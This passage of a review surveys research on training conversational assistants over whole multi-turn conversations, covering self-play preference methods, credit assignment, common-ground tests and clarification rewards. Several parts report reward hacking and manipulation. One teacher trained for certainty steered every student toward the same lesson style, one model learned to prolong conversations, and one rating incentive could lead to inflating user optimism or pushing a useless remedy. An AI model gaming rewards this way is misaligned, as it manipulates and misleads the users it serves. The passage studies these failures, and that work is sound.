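The expectation is over the ways the conversation may continue if $\pi$ writes the remaining replies. $P(z \succ \pi')$ is the chance that the resulting conversation $z$ beats one held by the opponent $\pi'$. The sum is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, added up over the remaining replies and weighted by $\beta$. The opponent starts from the beginning of the conversation, not from $x_h$, so a reply is compared even with conversations that never reached $x_h$.

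In training, the opponent is the current policy itself, an arrangement called self-play. The program holds two conversations from the same context and a preference model estimates which is better. Each round then changes the policy according to

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta\eta}\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-\beta\eta}\; e^{\eta\, Q^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(x,y)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The first two factors keep the new policy close to the starting model and to the previous round. The last factor favours replies that lead to winning conversations. Suppose two replies are equally likely at first, and conversations continuing from them win 60% and 40% of comparisons. With $\eta = 1$ and equal penalties, the odds between them become $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$, or about 55 to 45.

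### What a Nash equilibrium means here

A policy trained on a reward model learns to aim for the highest score, but people's preferences may not come from any score. For example, judges might prefer lesson style A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and a teacher who always uses A will lose most comparisons to one who always uses C. A teacher who picks each style a third of the time will win half of the comparisons against any rival.

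That mixed policy is a Nash equilibrium, a choice from which neither side can gain by switching. MTPO looks for the policy $\pi^*$ with the best result against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Shani and colleagues prove that, with the drift penalty included, exactly one such policy exists and MTPO approaches it. After $t$ rounds the remaining divergence is at most $32HB^2/(\beta^2(t+1))$, where $B$ bounds the size of the values $Q$, so dividing this bound by ten takes about ten times as many rounds. The proof assumes exact values for every possible conversation. The guarantee does not carry over to neural networks, because their values are estimates and the program leaves out the term that keeps each round close to the last.

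Both players in this game are copies of the assistant. The user is part of the environment, and the theorem does not guarantee that the equilibrium is good for them, since that depends on the judge's preferences.

### Education Dialogue

Shani and colleagues built a test called Education Dialogue, in which a teacher model explains a topic such as DNA or the French Revolution to a simulated student. The teacher does not know how each student prefers to learn, and some students become anxious or rude when taught differently. Google's Gemini wrote the original conversations and supplied the preference judgments. The teachers were small T5 language models with 770 million or 3 billion parameters.

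The comparison includes two ways of training on single replies. Both start from pairs of replies to the same conversation:

- For the *predicted effect*, the judge sees the two replies and guesses which will lead to a better interaction. Human raters of long conversations often receive a similar instruction.
- For the *simulated effect*, the program continues the conversation after each reply, and the judge compares the two finished conversations.

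For each kind of label, the researchers trained one teacher with ordinary RLHF and another with Nash-MD, an earlier single-turn method that also seeks an equilibrium. Multi-turn RLHF fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to whole conversations and then uses nearly the same optimizer as MTPO. MTPO-τ, a variant of MTPO, plays against a blend of the current policy and the starting model. The table shows how often each multi-turn method won when a language model, Flan-T5 XL, judged 1,600 conversations per comparison.

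| Opponent | Multi-turn RLHF | MTPO | MTPO-τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 78.8% | 90.9% | 90.7% |
| Predicted effect, RLHF | 60.1% | 60.8% | 64.6% |
| Simulated effect, RLHF | 59.2% | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Predicted effect, Nash-MD | 67.2% | 71.9% | 75.8% |
| Simulated effect, Nash-MD | 55.0% | 70.2% | 73.0% |
| Multi-turn RLHF | – | 56.7% | 58.8% |

Simulating the rest of the conversation before labelling made almost no difference, which suggests that short-sighted labels were not the whole problem. The teacher trained on predicted effects beat the one trained on simulated effects 51.5% of the time with RLHF and 51% of the time with Nash-MD. Both kinds of teacher lost to teachers trained with methods that optimized over the whole conversation.

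One likely reason is that a simulated label reflects how the old teacher would continue the conversation. If the old teacher asks how the student likes to learn but then lectures regardless, the question achieves nothing and gets a poor label. Once the teacher has learned to adapt, the question becomes valuable, but the label stays the same. Shani and colleagues give this as one explanation, along with the difficulty of judging a single reply's effect and the lack of comparisons between different conversation paths. Their experiment can't separate the three, but it shows that labels that accounted for the rest of the conversation were not enough in this setting, and that the horizon of the optimization also mattered.

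Gemini then judged 1,000 conversations for each comparison between the main methods. With the smaller teacher, multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn RLHF trained on predicted effects only 54.8% of the time, while MTPO-τ beat the same single-turn method 72.3% of the time. With the larger teacher, the figures were 82% and at least 93%. So for the smaller model, training on whole conversations with a fixed reward model helped little, and most of the improvement came from replacing the reward model with self-play preferences. This second test did not include the simulated-effect teachers.

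The goal these lessons reached is also narrower than it sounds. The judge's instructions describe a good interaction by qualities "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", such as clarity, enthusiasm and active participation. A win therefore means that Gemini rated the lesson favorably. No person took part, and nobody tested whether the simulated students had learned anything.

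### A longer horizon for the car dealer

The second experiment used a task from *LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of tests for reinforcement learning with language models. The agent plays a car dealer and the simulated user a customer. In one sample conversation, the customer asks for a Honda SUV with a backup camera, turns down an offer to go over its features and asks for the price. The agent's reward is the sale price, which a language model extracts from the finished conversation.

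Shani and colleagues used the task to check whether preferences can replace an explicit reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price scored 58.4. MTPO, which learned only from which of two conversations was better for the dealer, scored 57.1 with live preferences and 58.6 with a preference model trained in advance. Multi-turn RLHF with a reward model trained in advance scored 53.2. Preferences between whole conversations therefore carried enough information to train the model about as well as using the price itself.

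Each increase in that score means the customer pays more. The dealer has a long horizon, correct credit for its final result and a reason to find out what the customer wants, since knowing a customer's needs and budget also helps it charge them more. If customers judged the finished conversations instead, the same algorithm would train a different dealer. A longer horizon makes an assistant better at reaching whatever the judge rewards, but this helps the user only if the judge's preferences match the user's interests.

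The same issue arises outside test environments. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) trains commercial sales agents with one reward for the whole session and another for each reply. The reply-level reward comes from fixed rules about repetition, length and tone, so it doesn't measure whether the purchase suits the customer.

### One score for many replies

A single score for a whole conversation doesn't show which replies were good or bad, which is the problem of credit assignment. If an assistant misreads a date, notices the mistake and still makes the right booking, a good score rewards the misreading along with the recovery. A poor last reply after five good ones can also lead to a bad score, which discourages all six.

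A simple model shows how fast the signal weakens. Suppose a conversation has $n$ replies, and each contributes independently and equally to the variation in the final score. One reply then accounts for $1/n$ of that variation, and the correlation between its quality and the score is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.41 for six replies and 0.11 for eighty. Some real conversations are that long. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses video conversations between people that average 159 turns, about eighty per speaker, with one survey rating for each conversation. Real replies are not independent, and one decisive mistake may outweigh everything else, but *Sotopia-RL* (2025), which trains agents for social role-play, also describes single utterances as only weakly correlated with final success.

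### Comparing two continuations

The most direct remedy is to change one reply and see how the result changes. REFUEL, the method of *Regressing the Relative Future*, lets the current policy hold a conversation with a simulated user, returns to a randomly chosen point $x$, and samples two replies there, $y$ and $y'$. It plays each continuation to the end, giving finished conversations $z$ and $z'$, and a reward model scores both. The new policy minimizes

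$$\mathbb{E}\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(z) - r(z')\big]\right)^2.$$

The first bracket measures how far the new policy has shifted its preference towards $y$, and the second measures how much better the conversation went after $y$ than after $y'$. If that difference is 0.4 and $\eta = 1$, the odds of $y$ against $y'$ should rise by a factor of $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$. As in CollabLLM, the shared history cancels out, and a single comparison is noisy, but the average over many pairs approaches the true difference. Unlike CollabLLM's offline method, REFUEL generates new conversations as the policy changes.

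The REFUEL tests separate the effect of the horizon from that of covariate shift. Four versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were trained with the same kind of update. GPT-4 then compared their replies with those of the model before this training, over five turns with a simulated user.

| Average win rate | Trained on the last reply only | Trained on any reply, scored at the end |
|---|---|---|
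| Histories from a dataset | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| The model's own histories | 54.2% | 56.6% |

Each change added two or three points, and REFUEL combines the two. Its advantage appeared later in the conversation, as its win rate rose from 55.2% at the first turn to 58.6% at the fifth. The win rate of a Llama model almost nine times as large fell from 70.4% to 55.4%. The test used 500 conversations, so the win rate at any one turn has a standard error of about two points, and the differences in the table are not much larger.

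A second test took the user's messages from existing datasets, so the assistant's replies could not influence them. On the data that Anthropic collected for its early assistant, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons and the next-best method won 80.2%. On the other dataset, UltraInteract, REFUEL won 79.6%. Training on any reply with old histories won only 34.4% there, compared with 70.4% for training on the last reply alone. A longer horizon can therefore make a model worse when the training conversations differ from the ones it will have.

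### Learning a value for each reply

Playing out two conversations to learn about one reply is expensive. A critic is a second model that learns to predict the final result from a partly finished conversation, so that the program can score a reply without continuing the conversation every time. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, train a critic at the level of whole utterances and use its estimates to train the policy that writes the individual tokens, or word fragments. The critic learns from

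$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma V(s'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward for utterance $a$ in state $s$, $V(s')$ is the predicted value of the state that follows, and $\gamma$ slightly discounts later rewards. After a failed conversation the critic lowers its estimate for the last state, then for the state before it, and so on backwards. In a conversation of ten utterances the information has ten steps to travel. A critic that works token by token has hundreds or thousands, and Zhou and colleagues show that its worst-case error is larger by a factor of about $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ for utterances of up to $L$ tokens, or 7.6 when $L = 64$ and $\gamma = 0.95$.

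In Twenty Questions, the agent had to find one of 157 hidden words and lost a point for every turn without the right answer, so a question lowered the score immediately and could only help later. Ordinary PPO needed more than 100,000 games to get its average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. Part of this hundredfold difference comes from ArCHer's reuse of old games, which PPO discards. A guessing game is a favourable case because the rules determine who won. Zhou and colleagues avoided tutoring and open dialogue because testing them would have required costly user studies or measures that do not directly reflect success.

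### Dividing up the final score

Another group of methods keeps the single final score and divides it among the replies. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* had a language model read each transcript and its rating, then split the rating into positive or negative shares for each utterance. In one version, the model also received descriptions of the listener's face and voice. When one speaker asked "have you finished college?", the model gave the question a neutral or slightly positive share based on the text alone, but a negative share when it also had the listener's reactions.

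People who compared the resulting replies picked the untrained Llama 2 model as the one they would talk to again in 16.3% of cases, and the models trained on these shares in 20.0% and 21.3%. An older method using hand-designed rules for facial expressions did slightly better, at 23.3%. The model trained on a purely statistical division of the ratings did much worse, at 2.3%. Participants judged single replies to existing conversations. Li and colleagues would call this a static evaluation, because a reply has no effect on what the user says next.

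*Sotopia-RL* similarly has GPT-4o score each utterance in view of the whole episode and scales the scores by the outcome. *SAVOIR* (2026) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to credit each utterance with its average contribution across different combinations of the other utterances.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, let the division emerge from the outcomes. They train an extra model to predict a conversation's result as the sum of one contribution $v_k$ per reply. The version that did best overall then gives reply $k$ the share

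$$w_k = \frac{e^{v_k/\kappa}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/\kappa}}$$

of the actual result, where a small $\kappa$ concentrates the credit on one decisive reply and a large one spreads it evenly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in conversations with a simulated user.

| Training | Mathematics (accuracy, %) | Documents (BLEU) | Medical advice (diagnosis score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
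| Same final score for every reply | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Shares from a language model | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| Learned shares | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

The undivided score alone produced between half and nine tenths of the total improvement, so it is useful despite being noisy. Although the mathematics task is called tutoring, the simulated student has the full problem and reveals it piece by piece, and accuracy is measured on the assistant's answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues also asked three experts to agree on the best and worst reply in each of 32 conversations. The learned shares matched 48 of these 64 choices and Gemini 3 Pro matched 58, with 16 expected by chance. A strong language model can thus assign credit more as people do, but consulting one throughout training is slow and expensive. The language model that supplied shares in the table was much smaller.

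### Using the user's reaction

The user's next message is also evidence about the reply before it, as Clark and Schaefer's account implies. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses the simulated user's next reaction to assign credit to the preceding exchange, alongside the final reward for the task. Because the reaction is already part of the conversation, the method doesn't need extra continuations or a separate model to score each reply.

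Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, tested a similar idea on emotionally difficult conversations, such as comforting someone or regaining trust after a mistake. After each reply, the simulated user updates two numbers, one for how upset they are and one for their relationship with the assistant. If $m_h$ is the improvement after reply $h$ and $\bar m$ is the average improvement in that conversation, the reply's training signal is

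$$A_h = A + \alpha\,(m_h - \bar m).$$

$A$ measures how the whole conversation ended compared with others from the same starting point. Suppose three replies produce improvements of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.05. Their average is 0.02, so with $\alpha = 15$ the adjustments are 0, −0.45 and +0.45. These add up to zero, so the method moves credit between replies without changing the conversation's total.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored −22.4 before training, on a scale where 0 means the user ends as they began and 100 means the conversation fully succeeded. Training on the final result alone raised the score to −4.9. Adding the reply-level signal without subtracting the average gave +10.0, and the full method gave +22.4. When a different model played the user, the trained assistant scored +16.6, so part of the gain was specific to the simulator it had trained with. Zhu and colleagues also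 collected more than 4,000 human judgements, which ranked 15 existing models in much the same order as the simulator did. The human judges did not compare the newly trained models, so the study does not show whether they would have noticed the improvement.

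## The case for building common ground directly

The methods described so far evaluate a conversation by its result, by a judge's preference, or by the user's reaction. Researchers who study collaborative dialogue doubt that any of these measures shows whether two people have understood each other. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer, "Go learn Torch before debugging it." The engineer agrees and studies PyTorch, but the lead meant an older codebase written in Lua. Both would probably have rated the conversation highly when it ended, and a judge reading the transcript would have found no hesitation or contradiction in it.

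On this view, shared understanding is a state that the user and the assistant both have to maintain, and developers should test for and reward it directly. The final result is only weak evidence of it, because an assistant can succeed by guessing correctly what the user meant, or understand the user and still fail because the task is hard.

### Tasks with private information

In ordinary conversation, an observer can't tell exactly what each person has in mind. To avoid this problem, researchers use joint tasks in which each player has information that the other lacks. In the HCRC Map Task, a collection of recorded conversations published in 1991, one player describes a route and the other draws it on a slightly different map. Some landmarks are missing from one of the maps, have another name there or appear twice. If the first player says "the parked van" and the first player's map shows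 two vans, the second player may draw the route to the wrong one without either of them noticing.

Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, tested whether AI models can spot such cases. They used 13,077 expressions from 128 of these conversations. For each expression, annotators had separately recorded what the speaker meant and what the listener understood. The two matched 72.1% of the time. In the other cases, the players had different landmarks in mind or the listener had not yet settled on one. The researchers gave each conversation to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, to classify whether the players currently meant the same thing.

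| What the model had besides the conversation | Matches it recognized | Mismatches it recognized | How often it answered "same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.0% | 67.7% | 51.5% |
| Both maps | 82.2% | 51.8% | 72.7% |
| A written description of how the maps differ | 81.0% | 52.8% | 71.6% |
| Blank images | 22.0% | 91.0% | 18.4% |

The maps raised the model's overall accuracy from 61.4% to 73.7%, but answering "same" every time would have scored 72.1%. They also made the model worse at detecting mismatches, which are the cases that need repair. A landmark's presence on both maps shows only that the players could mean the same thing, but the model treated it as evidence that they did. The written description had almost the same effect as the maps, so the information caused the bias, not the images. Li, Gatt and Poesio tested only small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, and the bias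 was weaker in some of them. An assistant with access to a user's files could make the same mistake if it treated everything they can both see as something they have agreed on.

Later turns, where the players often correct or confirm an interpretation, were a better source of evidence. When the model had no maps but could read to the end of that stage of the route, its average F1 across matches and mismatches rose from 53.2 to 59.1.

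Researchers can also use private information to measure how well AI agents establish common ground themselves. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) had pairs of agents play 100 games of each of four cooperative puzzles.

| Puzzle | How the agents' information or abilities differ | Success | People in related experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract figures | One sees the target sequence and the other has to reproduce it | 34% | 78–96% |
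| Grid | Both see the grid, but one can place only X and the other only O | 73% | about 80–90% |
| Scenes | Each sees the same picture with different objects missing | 80% | about 70–85% |
| Map | One sees the obstacles and the other moves | 55% | about 87% |

The comparison with humans is rough because the human figures come from tasks with different formats. Both agents were GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Unsuccessful pairs often repeated an approach that had already failed. Hernandez and Wilson sorted the failures into six types and added an instruction against each type to the agents' prompts. In 200 further games, the average success rate was 70.5%, up from 60.5%. So some of the weakness came from behavior that a prompt can change without a new training reward.

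A building game allows a more exact definition of a useful message. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy give three Directors one side view each of a structure made of large Lego blocks, and a Builder has to assemble it from their instructions. Let $D$ be the facts in a Director's private view, $B$ the facts that the board already shows, and $U$ the facts that the message conveys. The message is fully recoverable if

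$$\frac{|U \cap D|}{|U \cup (D \setminus B)|} = 1,$$

which means that it conveys everything the Director knows that the board doesn't show yet, and nothing that the Director's view doesn't support. If a Director knows four such facts, states three of them and adds a mistaken one, the ratio is 3/5. A developer could in principle reward each message by this ratio without waiting for the structure to be finished.

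The game also shows how much can go wrong in communication alone. A single model with all three views placed over 92% of the blocks correctly, counting blocks already in place at the start. When separate Directors and a Builder had to talk, the result fell to 39.9% with GPT-4.1-mini and 45.9% with GPT-5.4-mini, even though every agent could see all three views. The gap may overstate how much communication lowered the result, because the single model also had a tool that suggested legal moves towards the goal.

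### Agreements that only one side has made

The Torch conversation contains no sign of a misunderstanding, so reading the transcript more carefully wouldn't reveal one. Liu and colleagues instead have a model write multiple-choice questions about what the participants agreed, and each participant answers them alone. If two people choose different answers, they may have understood the agreement differently. The participants then check whether the difference is real and whether they had already discussed it. In 18 real meetings with 43 people, participants confirmed an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that they had not voiced.

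They also generated 300 test conversations with planted disagreements between two simulated people. GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of 32.2 when it listed the disagreements it suspected, and 49.5 when it wrote questions for the two people to answer. It still missed 42% of the planted disagreements. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to write such questions scored 51.8.

The same test could be given to a user and an assistant by asking each separately what they just agreed on. Matching answers would be direct evidence of common ground, which neither a satisfaction rating nor a successful result provides. But the user would have to take a short quiz, and Liu and colleagues trained only the model that writes the questions, not an assistant that avoids the disagreements.

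An agreement can also get lost after the conversation ends. Many assistants now keep a memory of earlier sessions, and *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to proposals stored in this memory. In one example, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without asking. One user accepts, while another moves on without responding. When the next pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it for the first user and ask the second.

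Chen and colleagues built 160 such scenarios, with 800 test cases. Their main measure, sensitivity, is the share of matched pairs in which the agent both acts on the accepted proposal and asks about the ignored one. They tested four models, all among their makers' cheaper ones, with six kinds of memory. The best of the 24 combinations scored 0.23. An agent that chose between acting and asking with equal probability would score 0.25, so most agents must have behaved much the same whether or not the user had accepted the proposal.

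More memory didn't solve the problem. With the full text of every earlier conversation, the four models scored between 0.03 and 0.14. When Chen and colleagues gave a Qwen model with one memory system the content of the assistant's past proposals, it carried out 53% of the ignored ones, up from 26%. Adding a note of whether the user had accepted each proposal raised sensitivity from 0.09 to 0.34 for Qwen and from 0.07 to 0.41 for DeepSeek. The models did better when someone had recorded the state of the common ground for them, but they still failed in most pairs.

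### Rewards for learning about the user

To train an assistant this way, a developer needs a score for each reply. One option is to track a belief $b_t$, a probability for each thing the user might want or each type of person they might be, and to reward a reply when the user's response improves that belief. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, developed such a method, known as CURIO. Leaving out a discount factor, the bonus for a reply is

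$$r_t = \phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t),$$

where $\phi$ measures how good the belief is. It can be the probability given to the truth, the logarithm of that probability, or the certainty of the belief regardless of the truth.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to shorten a report. They may want a one-page summary or the full report with some cuts, and the assistant considers these equally likely. It asks who will read the report, and the answer raises its estimate that the user wants the summary from 50% to 90%. The table gives the bonus, calculated with natural logarithms.

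| What $\phi$ measures | The user wants the summary | The user wants the full report |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true intent | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Logarithm of that probability | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| Certainty (negative entropy) | +0.37 | +0.37 |

The certainty bonus is the same in both columns because it doesn't depend on what the user really wants. If the belief is well calibrated, so that the favoured intent is right nine times in ten, the logarithmic bonus also averages $0.9 \times 0.59 - 0.1 \times 1.61 \approx 0.37$. The two bonuses differ on average when the assistant makes the belief more confident without making it more accurate.

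*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses the logarithmic version and shows what makes a question valuable. For a question $Q$, an answer $A$, an earlier conversation $x$ and a true goal $G^*$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x) = \log \frac{P(A \mid G^*, Q, x)}{P(A \mid Q, x)}.$$

The right-hand side compares how likely a user with the true goal is to give the answer with how likely users in general are to give it. In the example, 90% of users who want a summary might give this answer, compared with 10% of those who want the full report. The average is 50%, and $\ln(0.9/0.5)$ is again 0.59. A question that everyone would answer the same way scores zero. The derivation assumes that the user had a fixed goal before the question, which isn't true of someone who works out what they want while answering.

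Rewarding the change in the assistant's belief, rather than its level, also removes an incentive to keep talking. Over a whole conversation the changes add up to $\phi(b_T) - \phi(b_0)$, however many turns it takes. If the reward at each turn were instead the belief's lead over chance, an assistant with a 90/10 belief would get another 0.4 for every extra turn. Wan and colleagues trained both versions, and the one rewarded for the level learned to prolong conversations.

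They tested the method on Education Dialogue, simulated lessons from Shani and colleagues. Each simulated student preferred either hands-on activities or stories, and after every turn a separate model guessed which. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared the resulting lessons with those of a teacher trained only on a reward for the whole conversation.

| Bonus added to the whole-conversation reward | Wins on adapting to the student | Wins on conversation quality |
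|---|---|---|
| Change in the probability of the true type | 75.3% | 40.3% |
| Change in its logarithm | 74.0% | 57.5% |
| Level of the probability | 63.0% | 40.5% |

The teacher without a bonus rarely found out how the student liked to learn unless the student happened to mention it. This suggests that scoring the whole conversation may not be enough to teach an assistant to understand its user. However, the quality judge that gave the score didn't know the student's preference, and one that did might have reduced the gap. Only the logarithmic bonus improved both measures.

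The certainty bonus failed. The teacher trained with it pushed every student towards hands-on lessons, even one who had said they preferred stories. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior", because the teacher acted to make the guessing model classify every student as the same type. The teacher did best with students who liked hands-on work and worst with the others.

The bonuses based on accuracy avoid this problem, but they require the user's true type, which the developer knows only if they wrote the user. *InfoPO* (2026) needs no such label because it rewards a turn by how much the user's response changes the model's next action, compared with a version in which the response is hidden. Such a change isn't always an improvement, so InfoPO also rewards the final result. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses a frozen copy of a model to measure the gain in the probability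 of the right answer, because scores from the model in training could drift as it changes.

Intent-aware rewards look at the final output instead. In *Prism* (2026), Liao, Liao and Zhao play the conversation forward, as CollabLLM does, and score the resulting text by

$$R^* \approx \sum_i m_i\, p_i,$$

where $m_i$ is the importance of word fragment $i$ for expressing the user's intent and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave it. If the user wants a travel plan, "Okinawa" matters more than "the", so a question earns more if it makes the model confident about the destination. This has the same weakness as the certainty bonus, since a model can be confident about the wrong island.

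All of these rewards improve the assistant's belief about the user. They don't measure what the user believes about the world, or even whether the user has understood the assistant. If someone wants to treat an infection with a useless remedy, an assistant can earn the full bonus by finding out which remedy they have in mind and why they trust it. It would earn the same bonus whether it then used that knowledge to explain the mistake or to argue more persuasively for the remedy.

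### What users think of being asked

Questions can take time and annoy people, but in *Prism* the annoyance depended on how the assistant asked them. The assistant asks independent questions together in a table and holds back those that depend on earlier answers, so a traveller chooses a destination before choosing activities. Liao and colleagues report that tasks took 34.8% less time and ratings were 14.4% higher than with an assistant that asks its questions one after another.

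In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied people with real questions about their own health. In the first study, eight of ten participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for at least four turns before answering over one that answered immediately and then asked questions. In the second, the assistant gave longer answers with questions in the middle or at the end, and only one of ten participants replied to those questions directly. Others hadn't noticed them or thought they were rhetorical.

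For the main comparison, 130 people used two assistants in random order: Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version trained to ask questions, which appeared in a separate column from its answers. Participants preferred the questioning assistant for helpfulness, relevance of its questions, fit with their situation and understanding of their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which assistant they would choose next time. Conversations with the questioning assistant were longer, at 4.5 turns instead of 3.7, and the increase came from people who were trying to explain a symptom. Sayres and colleagues can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the new layout, and they didn't check whether people got better information.

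Annoyance may be the smaller problem. In *Is That Clear?* (November 2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues examined how carefully people check an answer after the assistant has asked them questions. They recruited 180 people, most of whom used AI daily or weekly, and gave each person three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. For example, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, but the user could choose to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

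Half the participants got a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences and then got one based on their answers. For the first group, the program chose at random between the same options. All the texts were about 200 words long and prepared in advance. Each participant saw one correct recommendation and two that each broke one requirement, for instance by suggesting that they fit the lock themselves with a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, and participants could accept each recommendation or mark parts to change.

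| Result | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The participants found the questions useful and not much extra effort, rating them about 8 out of 10 for usefulness and 2.8 out of 7 for effort. They also asked for fewer changes based on personal preference, which suggests that the questions had already brought out those preferences. They didn't trust the assistant more in general, but they checked this recommendation less.

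The effect was strongest where the assistant had asked a question. When the error was in a part covered by a question, participants accepted the recommendation 60% of the time and named the error 23% of the time, compared with 43% and 37% when the error was elsewhere. They seem to have treated the whole subject as settled, although their answer about who should fit the lock had established nothing about the delivery date. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether this came from the exchange itself or from reading a text that matched the participants' choice, since the two always went together.

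The questions didn't make participants worse at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. Participants accepted more of both, and the gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. Whether this does harm depends on how many errors the questions prevent. The experiment fixed the error rate at two in three for both groups, but a real assistant should make fewer mistakes after learning more. If the acceptance rates carried over, questions would have to prevent a quarter of the assistant's errors for users to accept no more wrong answers than before, because $39/52 = 0.75$.

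The decisions had no real consequences, and people may check more carefully when their own money is at stake. On the other hand, the errors in the main study were fairly easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement and only one identified a factual error that contradicted the linked source, so Zheng and colleagues left out factual errors.

### Knowing when to ask

Defenders of direct training for common ground reply that the skill includes knowing when to ask as well as how. In this report's example, the first question raises the chance of a correct reply by 40 percentage points. A second question that raised it from 90% to 99% would be worth asking only if it took the user very little effort. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) analyses this trade-off for preferences that tend to go together. An assistant can infer some of these preferences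 from others, which saves the user effort, but inference has systematic biases that asking can reduce.

Several training methods and tests of 2026 include the cost:

- *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores whole conversations. The assistant earns credit for identifying a hidden intent and loses some for the length of the interaction and for asking after the intent is already clear.
- *When and What to Ask* (2026) scores each turn against a list of missing details. Answering too early costs 2.0 and a question about none of them costs 0.8, while a question earns 0.8 for covering at least one and 1.0 for covering all.
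- *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) adds a capped bonus for what a question brings out to an estimate of how well the conversation will go afterwards. A question that reveals nothing gets no bonus and a penalty for the wasted turn.
- *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants with a limited number of questions, using open, multiple-choice and yes-or-no formats that take different amounts of effort to answer.

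The third of these is already a mixture of two positions, since it rewards both a better belief and the conversation that follows.

An assistant also has to act on its uncertainty. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied visual puzzles in which an agent gathers evidence and decides when to answer. Before each action, the agent listed the answers it still considered possible. When the evidence was insufficient and the list still had several entries, untrained models answered anyway on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the puzzle. Training them with a reward based on what the evidence supported, so that a lucky guess earned nothing extra, reduced the rate to between 0.1% and 2.2%. Most of the improvement came from waiting longer before answering, and the agents didn't become better at choosing what to look at. The study involved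 no users, so nobody had to sit through the extra steps.

Such training can't help if the model doesn't recognize that it is uncertain. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI partner picks it from 24 similar ones. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 became less certain when the instructions were vaguer, as they should. But when more of the available pieces fitted the description, the models' error rate rose from 19% to 50% while their stated uncertainty hardly changed. When the puzzle was shown as images, the models asked for clarification on between 3.5% and 16.7% of turns.

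Poelitz and colleagues then showed recorded moves to 210 people, who judged them from the describer's side without seeing the chosen piece. With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell wrong from right. When the messages described the piece precisely and expressed doubt about moves the researchers knew to be wrong, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the correct ones. In another version, the messages expressed doubt when the model was uncertain. People deferred to those warnings too, but their decisions were no better, because the model was often unsure about moves that were correct.

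## The case for judging advice after its consequences are seen

An assistant can understand what a user wants and still give bad advice, and the user may not find out until they have acted on it. Someone who asks which television to buy can judge right away whether the assistant was clear and polite, but the quality of the advice depends on the television. A rating at the end of the conversation is therefore partly a forecast of how the purchase will turn out, based largely on what the assistant has just said. An assistant trained to earn high ratings can raise them by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic.

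Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that RLHF is systematically biased because evaluators have to guess the consequences of advice, and that they should see those consequences before they rate it. Showing them more of the conversation doesn't solve the problem, because raters who compare two whole conversations of eight replies each still have to guess what happens afterwards. The timing of the judgement may therefore matter more than the number of turns it covers.

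### Foresight value and hindsight value

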